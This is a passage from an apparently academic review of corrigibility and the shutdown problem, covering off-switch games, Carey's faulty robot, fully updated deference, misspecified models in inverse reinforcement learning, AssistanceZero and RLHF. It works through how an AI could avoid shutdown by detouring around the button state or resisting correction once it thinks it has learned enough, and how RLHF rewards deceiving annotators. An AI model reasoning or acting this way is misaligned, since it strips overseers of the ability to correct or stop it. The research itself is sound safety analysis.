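Hard-coding the response does help. Suppose the robot always shuts down when told to, even if it calculates that another action is better. The human can then recommend the safe action first and order a shutdown if the robot reaches the button state anyway. A correct robot takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one shuts down and earns 0, so the game's expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The human doesn't need to know in advance which robot she has, because only the faulty one disregards her first recommendation.

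This gain disappears if the robot can reach the result of the risky action by a route that avoids the button state. The faulty robot's model correctly includes its hard-coded obedience and the human's occasional random orders. By its formula, any shutdown order would be one of these random orders, and it can reliably avoid them only by staying out of the button state. It therefore takes the detour, and the 5 per cent chance of losing 50 makes the value of the game negative again.

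One possible remedy is to reward the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, the correct robot shuts down too, and the human gets nothing. Carey also tries a simple version of utility indifference, proposed by Stuart Armstrong, which gives the robot a reward for shutting down equal to what it would have expected from carrying on. This makes the robot indifferent between the two once it is in the button state, but it may still prefer to enter or avoid that state. If the detour around the button state brings a small loss, the robot enters the state and the game is worth 0.9. If the detour brings a small gain, perhaps because the robot can use the parts of the shutdown mechanism for something else, it takes the detour. Carey thinks a small gain is just as realistic as a small loss. Matching the shutdown reward to the value of the detour would leave the robot exactly indifferent, and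 its choice would then often be undefined.

### What a shutdown button is for

Carey accepts that the off-switch theorems hold for a robot whose prior and reward function contain no errors. He objects that people want an off switch for when every other assurance has failed and the robot is ignoring its operators for a reason nobody foresaw. A proof that assumes a correct prior and reward function leaves out that case, which matters most.

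He does not estimate how likely such errors are, but he argues that they are realistic because nobody can carry out Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and value functions. A real system would therefore rely on many approximations, each of which could contain a bug or a misunderstanding. A wrong prior could produce the same failures as the sign error, and he expects related problems from a badly chosen discount rate.

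Carey concedes that a shutdown button can work only if some part of the system does, but he wants that part to be small. He proposes a simple module, ideally one that programmers can verify rigorously, that watches for shutdown commands and can override everything else. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove the module and some small incentive to keep it, even when the reward function, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. He thinks such a system is feasible but does not construct one.

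Some later work also tries to make shutdown depend on fewer assumptions. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent separate utility terms for deference and for keeping the off switch accessible, and ranks the task reward last. A sign error in the task reward then cannot outweigh a shutdown order, although an error in the deference term still could. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, addresses a related problem, that an AI with a partially learned goal often has a reason to resist further training. He looks for ways to construct goals that lead the AI to accept updates.

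### Missing features and disobedience

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examine milder mistakes than a sign error and also ask what a robot gains by disobeying. In each round of their game, the human orders an action and the robot decides whether to obey. The reward of an action is a weighted sum of its features. The human knows the weights, θ, and the robot infers them from her orders. As in Theorem 2 of the off-switch game, she is noisily rational, so she orders an action with probability proportional to exp(reward/β).

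If the robot's model is correct, the best policy is to estimate θ by its posterior mean and take the action that is best for that estimate. On average, this policy is never worse than obeying every order. If the human makes mistakes, it eventually does strictly better, because the robot learns what she wants and stops copying her mistakes. The argument uses realizability in the step where the robot's estimate converges to the true θ.

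Their simulations use 10 actions per round, 10 features and β = 2, with the weights and features drawn from standard normal distributions. To test wrong models, they either left out some of the features that the human's reward depends on or added irrelevant ones. The robot uses maximum likelihood, so it has no prior and picks the weights that make the orders so far most probable. With features missing, the robot was less obedient than with the true model, and it sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeys. With extra features, it was more obedient than with the true model and still converged to the largest possible gain, since it could learn that the irrelevant weights were zero.

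A robot that infers reward weights from a human's orders follows an order only if some set of weights would make the ordered action best. Milli and colleagues give an example with three actions whose two features are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose these are restaurants, scored on cheapness and closeness, and the human orders a table at the middle one. No pair of weights makes that restaurant the single best choice, so the robot will never book it. If she chose it because of a nut allergy, a third feature for nut-free kitchens would explain the order, and a robot with that feature could follow it. Each extra feature gives the robot more ways to explain an order.

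Milli and colleagues also studied a robot that is wrong about how noisy the human is. This error doesn't change the robot's actions if it estimates the weights by maximum likelihood. The probability of an order depends on the weights only through θ/β, so a robot that believes β is 1 when it is really 2 estimates weights half as large. This halves every action's estimated reward and leaves the ranking unchanged. The error can change the robot's actions if it uses the posterior mean, because the prior favours weights of a certain size. The noisier the robot thinks the human is, the more the prior outweighs the evidence. The posterior mean gives the optimal policy when the model is correct, but it is less robust to this error than maximum likelihood, which only approximates that policy. This robustness covers only errors about the amount of noise, not systematic mistakes by the human.

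### Detecting a missing feature

The same maximum likelihood robot will follow the human's first order whenever some choice of weights would justify it, provided the limit on the size of the weights is large enough. If its list of features is complete and orders that no weights would justify are rare, it should therefore follow nearly every first order.

Milli and colleagues turn this into a test. For an initial period, the robot obeys every order and records whether it would have followed that order if it had been the first. If the share it would have followed is not close to 1, the robot concludes that its model is probably wrong and keeps obeying every order. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimates. In simulations with an initial period of ten orders, the robot with the test earned more reward than the one without it when features were missing from the robot's model, and just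 as much when none were.

The test detects missing features only when the human orders an action that no weighting of the remaining features would make best. With ten actions and nine features drawn at random, some set of weights almost always makes each action best, so a robot that lacked just one of the ten features would almost always pass.

Carey's reply concerns errors that the robot could not detect however long it obeyed. Suppose the human repeatedly chooses a good action over a bad one, but the robot's world model represents both as the same action. Whenever the robot decides to perform that action, it performs the bad one. During the initial period, the human appears to order the same action every time, so the robot predicts her orders perfectly and passes the test. It then performs the bad action forever. If the good action was to shut down, the robot permanently ignores shutdown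 orders.

### Fully updated deference

The errors discussed so far are present from the start. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a further objection in *Problem of fully updated deference*, about what happens when the robot has finished learning.

Suppose an AI considers three possible utility functions and gives each a probability of 1/3. The best outcome for any one of them is worth 1 under that function and 0 under the others. If the AI pursues one of them, its expected utility is 1/3. It also believes that the humans know which function is correct and that, if they shut it down and pursue their own aims, the result will be worth 0.6 under that function, so it prefers shutdown to pursuing any one of the three.

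But the AI can also refuse to shut down, watch the humans until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue that function itself. If it loses little value while learning, this is worth nearly 1, so the AI prefers it to shutdown. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had mentioned this possibility as a limitation of the off-switch game. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where the AI can get information as well as on how well calibrated it is.

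Even if the AI remains uncertain about the reward function, at some point it will expect no further evidence to be worth collecting. It then averages over its remaining uncertainty and acts like an agent with a fixed goal. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to avoid shutdown now, before it has learned anything.

Making the AI believe that it cannot learn the correct function from human behaviour would not prevent this, because the AI would also learn nothing from a human reaching for the switch and so would lose its reason to defer. Yudkowsky thinks the AI would have to believe that its own conclusions will be worse than the humans' even after it has considered all the evidence, including their wish to shut it down. He knows of no formal proposal that achieves this. It is hard to explain why the AI would not simply update on that wish and trust its updated conclusions.

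Whether the problem matters depends on realizability. If the true utility function is among those the AI considers and the evidence can single it out, an AI that stops deferring does so because it knows what people want. If the true function is missing, the AI settles on another one and then resists both correction and attempts to change its learning rule. Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. While the AI is uncertain about the colour, it values what people can tell it, but people are no longer useful to it once it learns that the colour is red.

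### Russell's replies

Stuart Russell, a co-author of the assistance game papers and founder of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), answered this argument in an exchange with Yudkowsky that Alexander published. Russell argued, among other things, that "keep observing" is itself an action, so the off-switch result applies to it. Unless the robot is certain what the human would decide, it should tell her it intends to keep observing and let her stop it. Russell also asks what the problem is if observing is guaranteed to be harmless.

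The off-switch game has only one round, so it leaves out the incentive to stay switched on for later rounds. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave describe a game of 100 rounds with two possible actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot correctly infers that the first action is bad, but it stays on because the second might be good and there are 99 rounds left. The robot's model is correct in this example, and its disobedience may serve the human well. The robot does obey if the human can also reply "wait", which rejects the proposal without ordering a shutdown, because it can then infer from a shutdown order that it has nothing worthwhile left to propose.

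Russell's main answer is that an assistance game should start from a weak prior, which spreads its probability over a very wide range of utility functions, and converge gradually. An AI that becomes certain of a terrible goal must have started with zero probability on everything else. In the paperclip case, somebody would have had to program it to believe that people want a universe full of paperclips and that only the colour is in doubt. Russell adds that if the prior excludes the true utility function but includes one that is 0.1 per cent different, people would probably still be far better off than they could manage by themselves. By 0.1 per cent different, he means that maximising that function gives people at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had.

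Yudkowsky replies that, for any learning rule anyone now knows how to write, the fully updated average will be far from human values, and maximising it will destroy everything people care about. He grants that a rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, and that a perfect rule might exist. But he argues that an AI that had one would be safe because its goal was right, and that it still wouldn't let anyone switch it off, so a programmer who left out one line of the rule couldn't add it later. Alexander concludes that the disagreement depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

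The figure of 99.9 per cent does not settle this, because Russell measures the difference between the two utility functions by the outcomes they lead to. It remains unclear whether a class that omits the true function will contain such a close substitute. In Milli and colleagues' simulated world, the harm from leaving out a feature can be modest. If ten features matter equally and a robot knows the weights of nine, the action it ranks highest out of ten random ones gives the human about 95 per cent of the attainable reward on average. But suppose the robot divides a budget among ten goods and the value to the human is the product of the ten amounts. A robot that doesn't know about the tenth good spends nothing on it, so the product is zero. The harm from the same omission depends on how the features combine and how much control the robot has over them. Russell and Yudkowsky differ in what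 they expect here, and neither offers a proof.

### How much a broader prior helps

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) defends the idea behind the assistance game approach. He argues that a human request to shut down is a credible signal that continuing could be catastrophic, so an agent that receives one should raise its estimate of that risk. In his view, critics who expect the agent to resist must assume that it will be badly confused about human preferences, or largely indifferent to them, even when people state them emphatically. He thinks these critics need to spell out and defend that assumption.

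Carey's faulty robot is an example of such confusion, and a slightly broader prior would prevent it. Suppose the robot gives a 1 per cent chance to the minus sign and one recommendation in a hundred is random, so that the chance of a wrong recommendation is 0.5 per cent. The human recommends the safe action, which she does with probability 0.995 if the sign is minus and θ is 1, and with probability 0.005 under every other hypothesis. The recommendation therefore multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by 199, raising its probability from 0.5 per cent to about one half. The expected value of the risky action falls from about 27 to about −11, and the robot takes the safe action. A prior chance of slightly more than half a per cent for the minus sign would have been enough.

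This supports Russell's view that a dogmatic prior causes the harm, as does Milli and colleagues' advice to err on the side of too many features. But somebody had to think of the sign error before including it, and Carey expects the errors that matter to be ones nobody anticipated. No prior over reward functions would help the robot that confuses two actions, because its mistake is in another part of the model.

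Carey also doubted that anyone could compute with a sufficiently broad prior. Later work has weakened this objection. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable method for solving assistance games, and reports that it gave effective help in a Minecraft environment with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. However, even a very large class of reward functions can omit the true one. For example, the class of all weightings of nine features is infinite, but it excludes every reward that depends on a tenth feature.

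A person may also have no true utility function to include in the class the robot considers. *The Specification Trap* (2025) cites the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. If he was right, a person does not have a single utility function for the robot to estimate, and enlarging the class cannot make it contain a true one.

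Even a prior that includes the truth is of little use without a model of human behaviour. *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences?* argues that a prior over preferences and a rule for updating it cannot be chosen separately, since an AI can deduce preferences from observations only if it has a joint prior over preferences and observations. The corrected version of Carey's robot obeyed because it knew that the human seldom errs. If it wrongly believed that half of her recommendations were random, the same recommendation would only triple the odds of the decisive hypothesis, raising its probability from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. The robot would still value the risky action at about 27 and would take it.

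In a comment on the post with Freedman, Gleave makes a similar point with the example of an AI convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream. When she asks for chocolate, the AI decides that she is biased against admitting her plain tastes. Another commenter argues that users' irrationality is not a problem if the AI knows exactly how they are irrational. On this view, fully updated deference does harm when the prior over values or the model of human behaviour is wrong.

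## Inferring preferences with a wrong model of human choice

Formally, a behavioural model is a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from an observed policy to a reward function that would have produced it under that model.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name the three most common behavioural models:

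- Optimality: the person always takes an action with the highest value.
- Boltzmann rationality: the probability of action a in state s is proportional to exp(Q*(s, a)/β). Here Q*(s, a) is the total reward the person can expect from taking a now and acting perfectly afterwards, and β is the temperature.
- Maximal causal entropy: the person follows the policy that maximises expected reward plus a bonus at each step, equal to a weight α times the entropy of her choice. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions.

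Boltzmann rationality and causal entropy maximisation sound alike but can make opposite predictions. Suppose one road leads to a single restaurant worth 10 and another leads to a thousand restaurants worth 9.9 each. With β = 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational person takes the first road slightly more than half the time. With α = 1, a person who maximises causal entropy takes the second road about 900 times as often as the first, because it leaves her more options.

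Nobody thinks people follow any of these models exactly. In the talk *Optimized Misalignment*, Anca Dragan, who co-wrote the assistance game papers, called the assumption of noisy rationality "completely wrong", though sometimes useful (Dragan, 2023). One response is to assume less about how people choose and learn more about it from data.

### The same behaviour from opposite goals

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies a learner that assumes nothing about how people choose. It describes a person as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all her rationality and biases. The learner knows her policy π perfectly and looks for pairs with p(R) = π.

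Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always returns π. There is also a pair with the opposite goal. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

If p is rational, −p is anti-rational, meaning that it picks the worst action for whatever reward function it receives. A rational woman who wants to be healthy therefore behaves exactly like an anti-rational woman who wants to be ill. Watching a woman in more situations does not reveal which kind she is, because the two pairs predict the same behavior in all of them.

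An agent that does not know which pair is right cannot rule out high regret by choosing a cautious policy. For any policy, the regret under R plus the regret under −R equals the gap between the best and worst possible values under R, because the policy's own value cancels. At least one of the two regrets is therefore at least half that gap. Choosing the R with the widest gap gives the bound that Armstrong and Mindermann take from earlier work: for every policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret.

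In many learning problems, a preference for simple hypotheses gets around results of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object, and argue that it does not help here. From any pair that fits, a short program can compute π by applying the planner to the reward function. The simplest pair therefore cannot be much simpler than π itself. But a few more lines of code turn π into any of three useless pairs:

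- a planner that always returns π, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a greedy planner, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever π does and 0 for anything else;
- the negatives of the greedy planner and its reward function.

These pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex because it has to include the strength of each of the person's biases. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair must include such details and also specify which part of the behaviour was a mistake, which can't be determined from π alone.

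The argument for this conjecture is informal, but the sign problem does not depend on it. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes two negations, so the two pairs have nearly the same complexity. A prior that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit could still favour one of them, but which one would depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that there is no settled account of what makes a language reasonable, and their results hold for languages that can express these basic operations briefly.

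In this setting, the learner's hypothesis class contains every planner and every reward function, so realizability holds. The learner still can't identify the person's reward function, because different pairs of planner and reward produce the same behaviour. It can narrow the class only by adding what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are claims about rewards or planners that no observation could establish. They point out that people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, so people must share some assumptions of this kind. A behavioural model such as Boltzmann rationality is a very strong normative assumption that rules out the person's real planner as well as the anti-rational one.

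### Which errors a behavioural model can tolerate

Skalse and Abate study how wrong a behavioural model can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. Suppose the learner assumes model f, but the person follows model g. If the person's reward function is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*). Given unlimited data, it infers a reward function R_h such that f(R_h) = g(R*). They assume that R* is in the learner's class of reward functions, so any error comes from the behavioural model.

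Their exact definition appears in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024). Let d be a measure of the distance between reward functions. Then f is ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance d(R₁, R₂) is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance d(R₁, R₂) is at most ε.
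3. Every policy that g can produce, f can produce too.
4. f and g are not the same.

The first condition guarantees that the learner ends up close to the truth even though its model is wrong. The second requires that it would also end up close to the truth if its model were right, which excludes cases where two mistakes happen to cancel. The third requires that the learner never sees behaviour that its model rules out.

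The distance d is a STARC metric, which compares how two reward functions rank all possible policies. It removes any part of each reward function that cannot affect this ranking, rescales what remains to length 1, and takes half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 if the two reward functions rank all policies identically, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated. When the distance is small, optimising one reward function in place of the other loses at most a small share of the gap between the best and worst policies.

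A Boltzmann or causal entropy model f is robust to g exactly when g(R) = f(t(R)) for some transformation t that never moves a reward function by more than ε. The person may therefore depart from the model only by behaving like somebody who follows it with a slightly different reward function. A different temperature is one such departure, because it only rescales the inferred rewards, as it did for Milli and colleagues' maximum likelihood robot.

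The 2023 paper used a yes-or-no standard in place of a distance. It asked whether the learner recovers a reward function with exactly the right optimal policies or, more demandingly, exactly the right ranking of all policies. These are the departures that each model tolerates:

| Assumed model | Right optimal policies | Right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | Fails even if the model is correct |
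| Boltzmann rationality | Any behaviour in which the best actions are the most likely and no action has probability zero | A wrong temperature only |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong entropy weight only |

The optimality model does badly because perfect choices reveal little about a person's preferences. Someone who always eats at her favourite restaurant never shows which of the others she likes better. If she sometimes goes elsewhere, the model implies that she likes both places equally.

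The Boltzmann model tolerates much more error in its assumptions if the learner only needs to know what is best. A person may make all kinds of mistakes, provided that in every situation she chooses the best action more often than any other. Systematic biases can break this condition, as when someone puts off her tax return on most evenings even though doing it would be better. The result about the full ranking is stricter. It allows any temperature but requires the same one in every state, so it doesn't cover somebody who chooses carefully at work and carelessly at the supermarket.

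### A small error in the discount rate

None of the three models tolerates any error in the discount rate, and the reason is a transformation called potential shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define a new reward function

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state that follows s. A person who discounts at rate γ receives γΦ(s′) on entering s′ and gives up Φ(s′) one step later, on leaving it. With discounting, the two amounts cancel. R₁ and R₂ therefore rank all policies in the same way for her, and under all three models they produce the same behaviour.

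Now suppose the learner assumes a discount rate of γ′. Rewriting R₂ in terms of γ′ gives

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + [γ′Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (γ − γ′)Φ(s′).

The part in square brackets is potential shaping at rate γ′, so it cancels at that rate. The last term remains as a reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) for every arrival in s′. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, this reward can outweigh R₁ however close γ′ is to γ.

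Skalse and Abate illustrate this with three states, where a person can go straight to the last state or pass through the middle one. Suppose the direct route gives a reward of 1. The longer route gives Ann 0 on the first step and 2 on the second, while it gives Beth −90 and then 102. Both discount at 0.9, so the longer route is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to Ann and −90 + 0.9 × 102 = 1.8 to Beth. They therefore behave identically, whether they choose perfectly or with Boltzmann noise.

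At a discount rate of 0.89, the longer route is worth 1.78 under Ann's reward function but only 0.78 under Beth's, less than the direct route is worth. Beth's reward function is Ann's with Φ = −100 at the middle state, so the leftover term is 0.01 × (−100) = −1. If the learner's error were only 0.0001, a Φ of −10,000 would have the same effect. A learner that assumes 0.89 cannot tell the women apart, yet at that rate their reward functions rank the routes differently.

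Judging the result by the true rate of 0.9 does not help. One of the reward functions that the learner cannot tell apart gives the longer route a reward of 90, followed by a penalty of 99.1. The route is then worth 1.8 at the learner's rate of 0.89, so this reward function fits the behaviour perfectly. But the route is worth only 0.81 at the true rate, so the function ranks the two routes in the wrong order for both women.

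The general theorem in the 2024 paper covers every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, which Skalse and Abate expect to include any model with exponential discounting. If the assumed discount rate is wrong at all, and actions affect what happens next, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The threshold is 0.5 because shaping with a very large potential function Φ and with its negative gives two reward functions that produce the same behaviour at one discount rate but rank policies in nearly opposite orders at the other. Any reward function the learner infers must be about 0.5 or more away from at least one of them.

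A parallel theorem covers the transition dynamics, the probabilities that actions lead to particular states. Suppose an action wins 1,000 or loses 1,000 with equal probability. It is worth nothing on average, so the person behaves as if it did not matter. A learner that puts the chance of winning at 0.51 values the same bet at 20, and raising the stakes would make the difference arbitrarily large. The same problem arises if the learner knows the odds but the person has them wrong, because her policy reflects her beliefs.

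In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected a nearly correct discount rate to give a nearly correct reward function. The later theorems show that it need not, though these are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to prove them. A learner with the wrong discount rate will still choose as the person did if it optimises its inferred reward at that same rate and in the same environment, because it picked the reward function to fit her choices. The error does harm when the learner uses that reward function with a different rate or in a different environment. The 2023 paper shows that none of the three models guarantees that such a transfer will succeed, even when the model is correct.

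Another theorem in the 2024 paper shows that, for any continuous behavioural model, an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can completely reverse the inferred ranking. This is less serious than it sounds. Suppose two options differ in value by 0.001 and β = 1. A Boltzmann-rational person picks the better one 50.025 per cent of the time, so a drop of 0.05 percentage points in the observed frequency makes the other one look better. But choosing the worse option loses her only 0.001 in value. Under the paper's metric, this is a total reversal because loss is measured relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, which is tiny here.

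One defence against the discount theorem is to exclude reward functions like Beth's from the learner's class. If the class contains only functions that reward a single transition, for instance, an error in the discount rate does no harm, because the rate no longer affects which policies are best. But Skalse and Abate warn that the true reward function must then lie in the smaller class. A designer who restricts the class to tolerate a wrong behavioural model therefore relies more on realizability for the reward.

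### When a better model gives a better reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion. According to the theory Dragan presented in her talk, an almost correct model of the person can have catastrophic effects on the inferred reward if it has a small error in just the wrong place. Under one further assumption, however, a better model of the person guarantees a better reward model.

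The assumption is log-concavity, which means that the logarithm of the probability of the person's behaviour, plotted against the reward parameters, is a curve that bends downwards everywhere. Under strong log-concavity, the curve always bends by at least some fixed amount m. The learner's estimate is the peak of the curve. If an error in the behavioural model changes the slope by at most g at any point, the peak moves by at most g/m, so a small error in the model causes only a small error in the reward. If the curve has a flat ridge, m is zero and the bound no longer limits the error.

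Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is false in most real cases. For example, Ann's and Beth's reward functions fit the same behaviour equally well, as do all the others that differ from them by potential shaping. They also object that many of the results require strong log-concavity, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether this condition usually holds. Dragan said that the condition is probably not true of human behaviour, "but almost".

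Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the ordinary straight-line distance between reward functions. Doubling every reward can move a function a long way by this measure without changing any decision. A function with very small rewards is close to its own negative, although the two rank policies in opposite order, so a small distance does not guarantee good decisions.

Some experimental evidence supports the hopeful view. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) cites experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) with a range of models from behavioural psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved. The worst-case theorems do not rule this out, since they show only that a better model does not guarantee a smaller error.

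### Options the person never considered

A behavioural model must also specify which options the person chose from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its bright wrapper makes it the only one she notices. A robot that assumes she also considered the cheaper, larger packet infers that she likes bright wrappers, high prices and fewer peanuts.

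They tested such errors in four simulated grids of 20 by 20 squares, in which some squares contain lava. The reward depends on lava, on reaching a goal and on the time taken. A simulated human demonstrates the best route on her own list, and the robot updates its beliefs on the assumption that she is Boltzmann-rational and chose from a different list. The robot's prior includes the true reward function. Regret here means the reward lost compared with a robot that made the same inference from the right list, so it can be negative. With 24 trials for each kind of error, the averages were:

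| Best route overall | Robot's list compared with the human's | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| On both lists | Too short | 0.04 |
| On both lists | Too long | −0.04 |
| On both lists | Some routes missing, some added | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's list | Too long | 0.228 |
| Only on the robot's list | Some routes missing, some added | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, but the worst trial in the last row had a regret of 24.7, in a world where reaching the goal is worth 2. The largest regret in the row above was 1.6.

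The figures of 0.04 and −0.04 are equal and opposite because of a result that Freedman and colleagues prove. Suppose the human would demonstrate the same route from either of two lists. If the robot's regret rises when it mistakes the first list for the second, it falls by the same amount when it mistakes the second for the first. When both mistakes are equally likely, the expected regret is zero. A wrong list can help by making the robot more confident in the true reward function. Real mistakes need not balance in this way, since people overlook some kinds of option far more often than others.

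The catastrophic cases occur when the human's demonstration is the worst route on the robot's list of routes she could have taken. In one example, she has only two routes, both bad, and picks the one with slightly less lava. The robot's list omits her other route and includes several that are shorter and cross less lava, so the robot infers that she wants to spend as long as possible in as much lava as possible. Its inference favours reward functions that rank her choice highly among the alternatives, and if her choice is the worst on the list under her true reward function R, it is the best under −R. The robot can make this error even though its model rules out anti-rational people.

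Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a long list, because a list that contains all the human's real options can't rank her choice last unless it was her only option. This makes the worst errors less likely, but other errors remain. The peanut shopper's robot had a list that was too long, and so did a robot in another experiment, which had a regret of 0.67. In that experiment, the human considered only routes that ended at the goal, so she never thought of one that avoided the lava.

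If the human does something that isn't on the robot's list, the robot can detect that its model is wrong and fall back on a safe policy. It can't detect any of the errors in the table this way, because in all of them it considers the human's choice possible.

### Learning how people choose

A learner could also try to infer the behavioural model from data. Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out learning the behavioural model and the reward function together from behaviour alone, even with a preference for simplicity, but it does not rule out learning the behavioural model from people whose goals are already known. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) do this in *AssistanceZero* by assigning goals to their subjects.

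In one assistance game, set in Minecraft, a person builds a house on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid of blocks with an assistant that doesn't know the design. Each possible house design is a goal, so there are about 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, whereas previous assistance games had fewer than 20. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each wrong change loses 1. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the design and the person's next actions, then plans with a tree search that uses these predictions.

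To obtain a behavioural model, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions. Each person saw the target design as a transparent overlay, so the researchers knew the reward function behind every action. In half the sessions, an experienced player who could not see the design acted as the assistant.

They compared eight models of human behaviour. Two, PPO and AlphaZero, are reinforcement learning methods that learn to build well from the reward alone, and PPO approximates Boltzmann rationality. Three imitate the recorded people. The other three use a method called piKL, which combines imitation with planning to find actions that earn reward but are also likely for a person. This table shows the best imitation and piKL models alongside the two reward-based ones. Prediction error is the average log loss on the actions of people building alone.

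| Model | Prediction error | Share of house built in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| piKL | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The two reward-based models build much faster than people do and predict them badly. If the errors are in nats, the PPO model does worse than a uniform guess over the game's roughly 20,000 actions, which would score about 9.9. Imitation predicts single actions well, but its small mistakes accumulate, so it builds too little. Laidlaw and colleagues also found that a model with memory of past actions predicted people better than one given only the current state, although their formal definition of an assistance game gives the human no memory.

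They trained the final assistant with the best piKL model and tested it with real people on houses it had not seen in training. Participants needed significantly fewer building actions with its help than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating one. The assistant also learned from corrections, removing the other wrongly placed blocks after a participant broke one or two.

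The piKL model is still wrong about people, so this is evidence that an assistant can be useful without a correct behavioural model. When Laidlaw and colleagues paired assistants with simulated humans they had not trained with, most of the assistants still reduced the human's work. But the experiment does not test whether an AI can learn what people value. The reward always had the right form, every possible house was in the assistant's hypothesis class, and the participants were trying to build a design the researchers had given them. For most things people care about, no researcher can supply the true reward function and record how people pursue it. Shah and colleagues (2019), cited by Skalse and Abate, tried to learn the behavioural model and the reward function in separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties.

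### Preference training of language models

The Boltzmann model is also the usual behavioural model in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for training AI assistants. Annotators compare two answers, A and B, and the training process assumes that they prefer A with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the reward function to be learned. This formula, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is Boltzmann rationality with two options and a temperature of 1.

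Laidlaw and colleagues note that annotators can be fooled into approving unhelpful answers, which gives the AI an incentive to deceive. An annotator judges an answer by what she believes about it, but the behavioural model treats her choice as evidence of how good the answer really is. Suppose 70 per cent of annotators prefer a persuasive wrong answer to a plain correct one because they don't notice the mistake. The inferred reward is then higher for the wrong answer by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Adding more annotators of the same kind makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. A different temperature would change the size of the difference but not its sign.

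Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models through assistance games instead. One language model would play a user with a task, and another, which could see the task description, would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low reward from the judge. The assistant would also have a reason to ask questions, because it would not know the task at the start. Dragan, too, hopes that large models' knowledge of human behaviour will lead to better human models, after what she described as years of little progress by other means. In Laidlaw and colleagues' proposal, the simulated user serves as the behavioural model. If real users leave out things that simulated users would mention, the assistant will misinterpret those omissions.

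## Causal influence diagrams and the assumption of a known graph

A causal influence diagram (CID) is a graph for working out what an AI system would gain by knowing or influencing, given the objective it maximises. Influence diagrams began as an aid for people facing a decision. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use them instead to predict the behaviour of machine learning systems. The nodes of the graph are variables, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first may directly affect the second. The arrows never form a loop. There are three kinds of node:

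- decision nodes, which the agent chooses;
- utility nodes, whose sum the agent maximises, and which have no outgoing arrows;
- structure nodes, also called chance nodes, which cover everything else.

An arrow into a decision node is called an information link. It means that the agent observes the variable before it decides.

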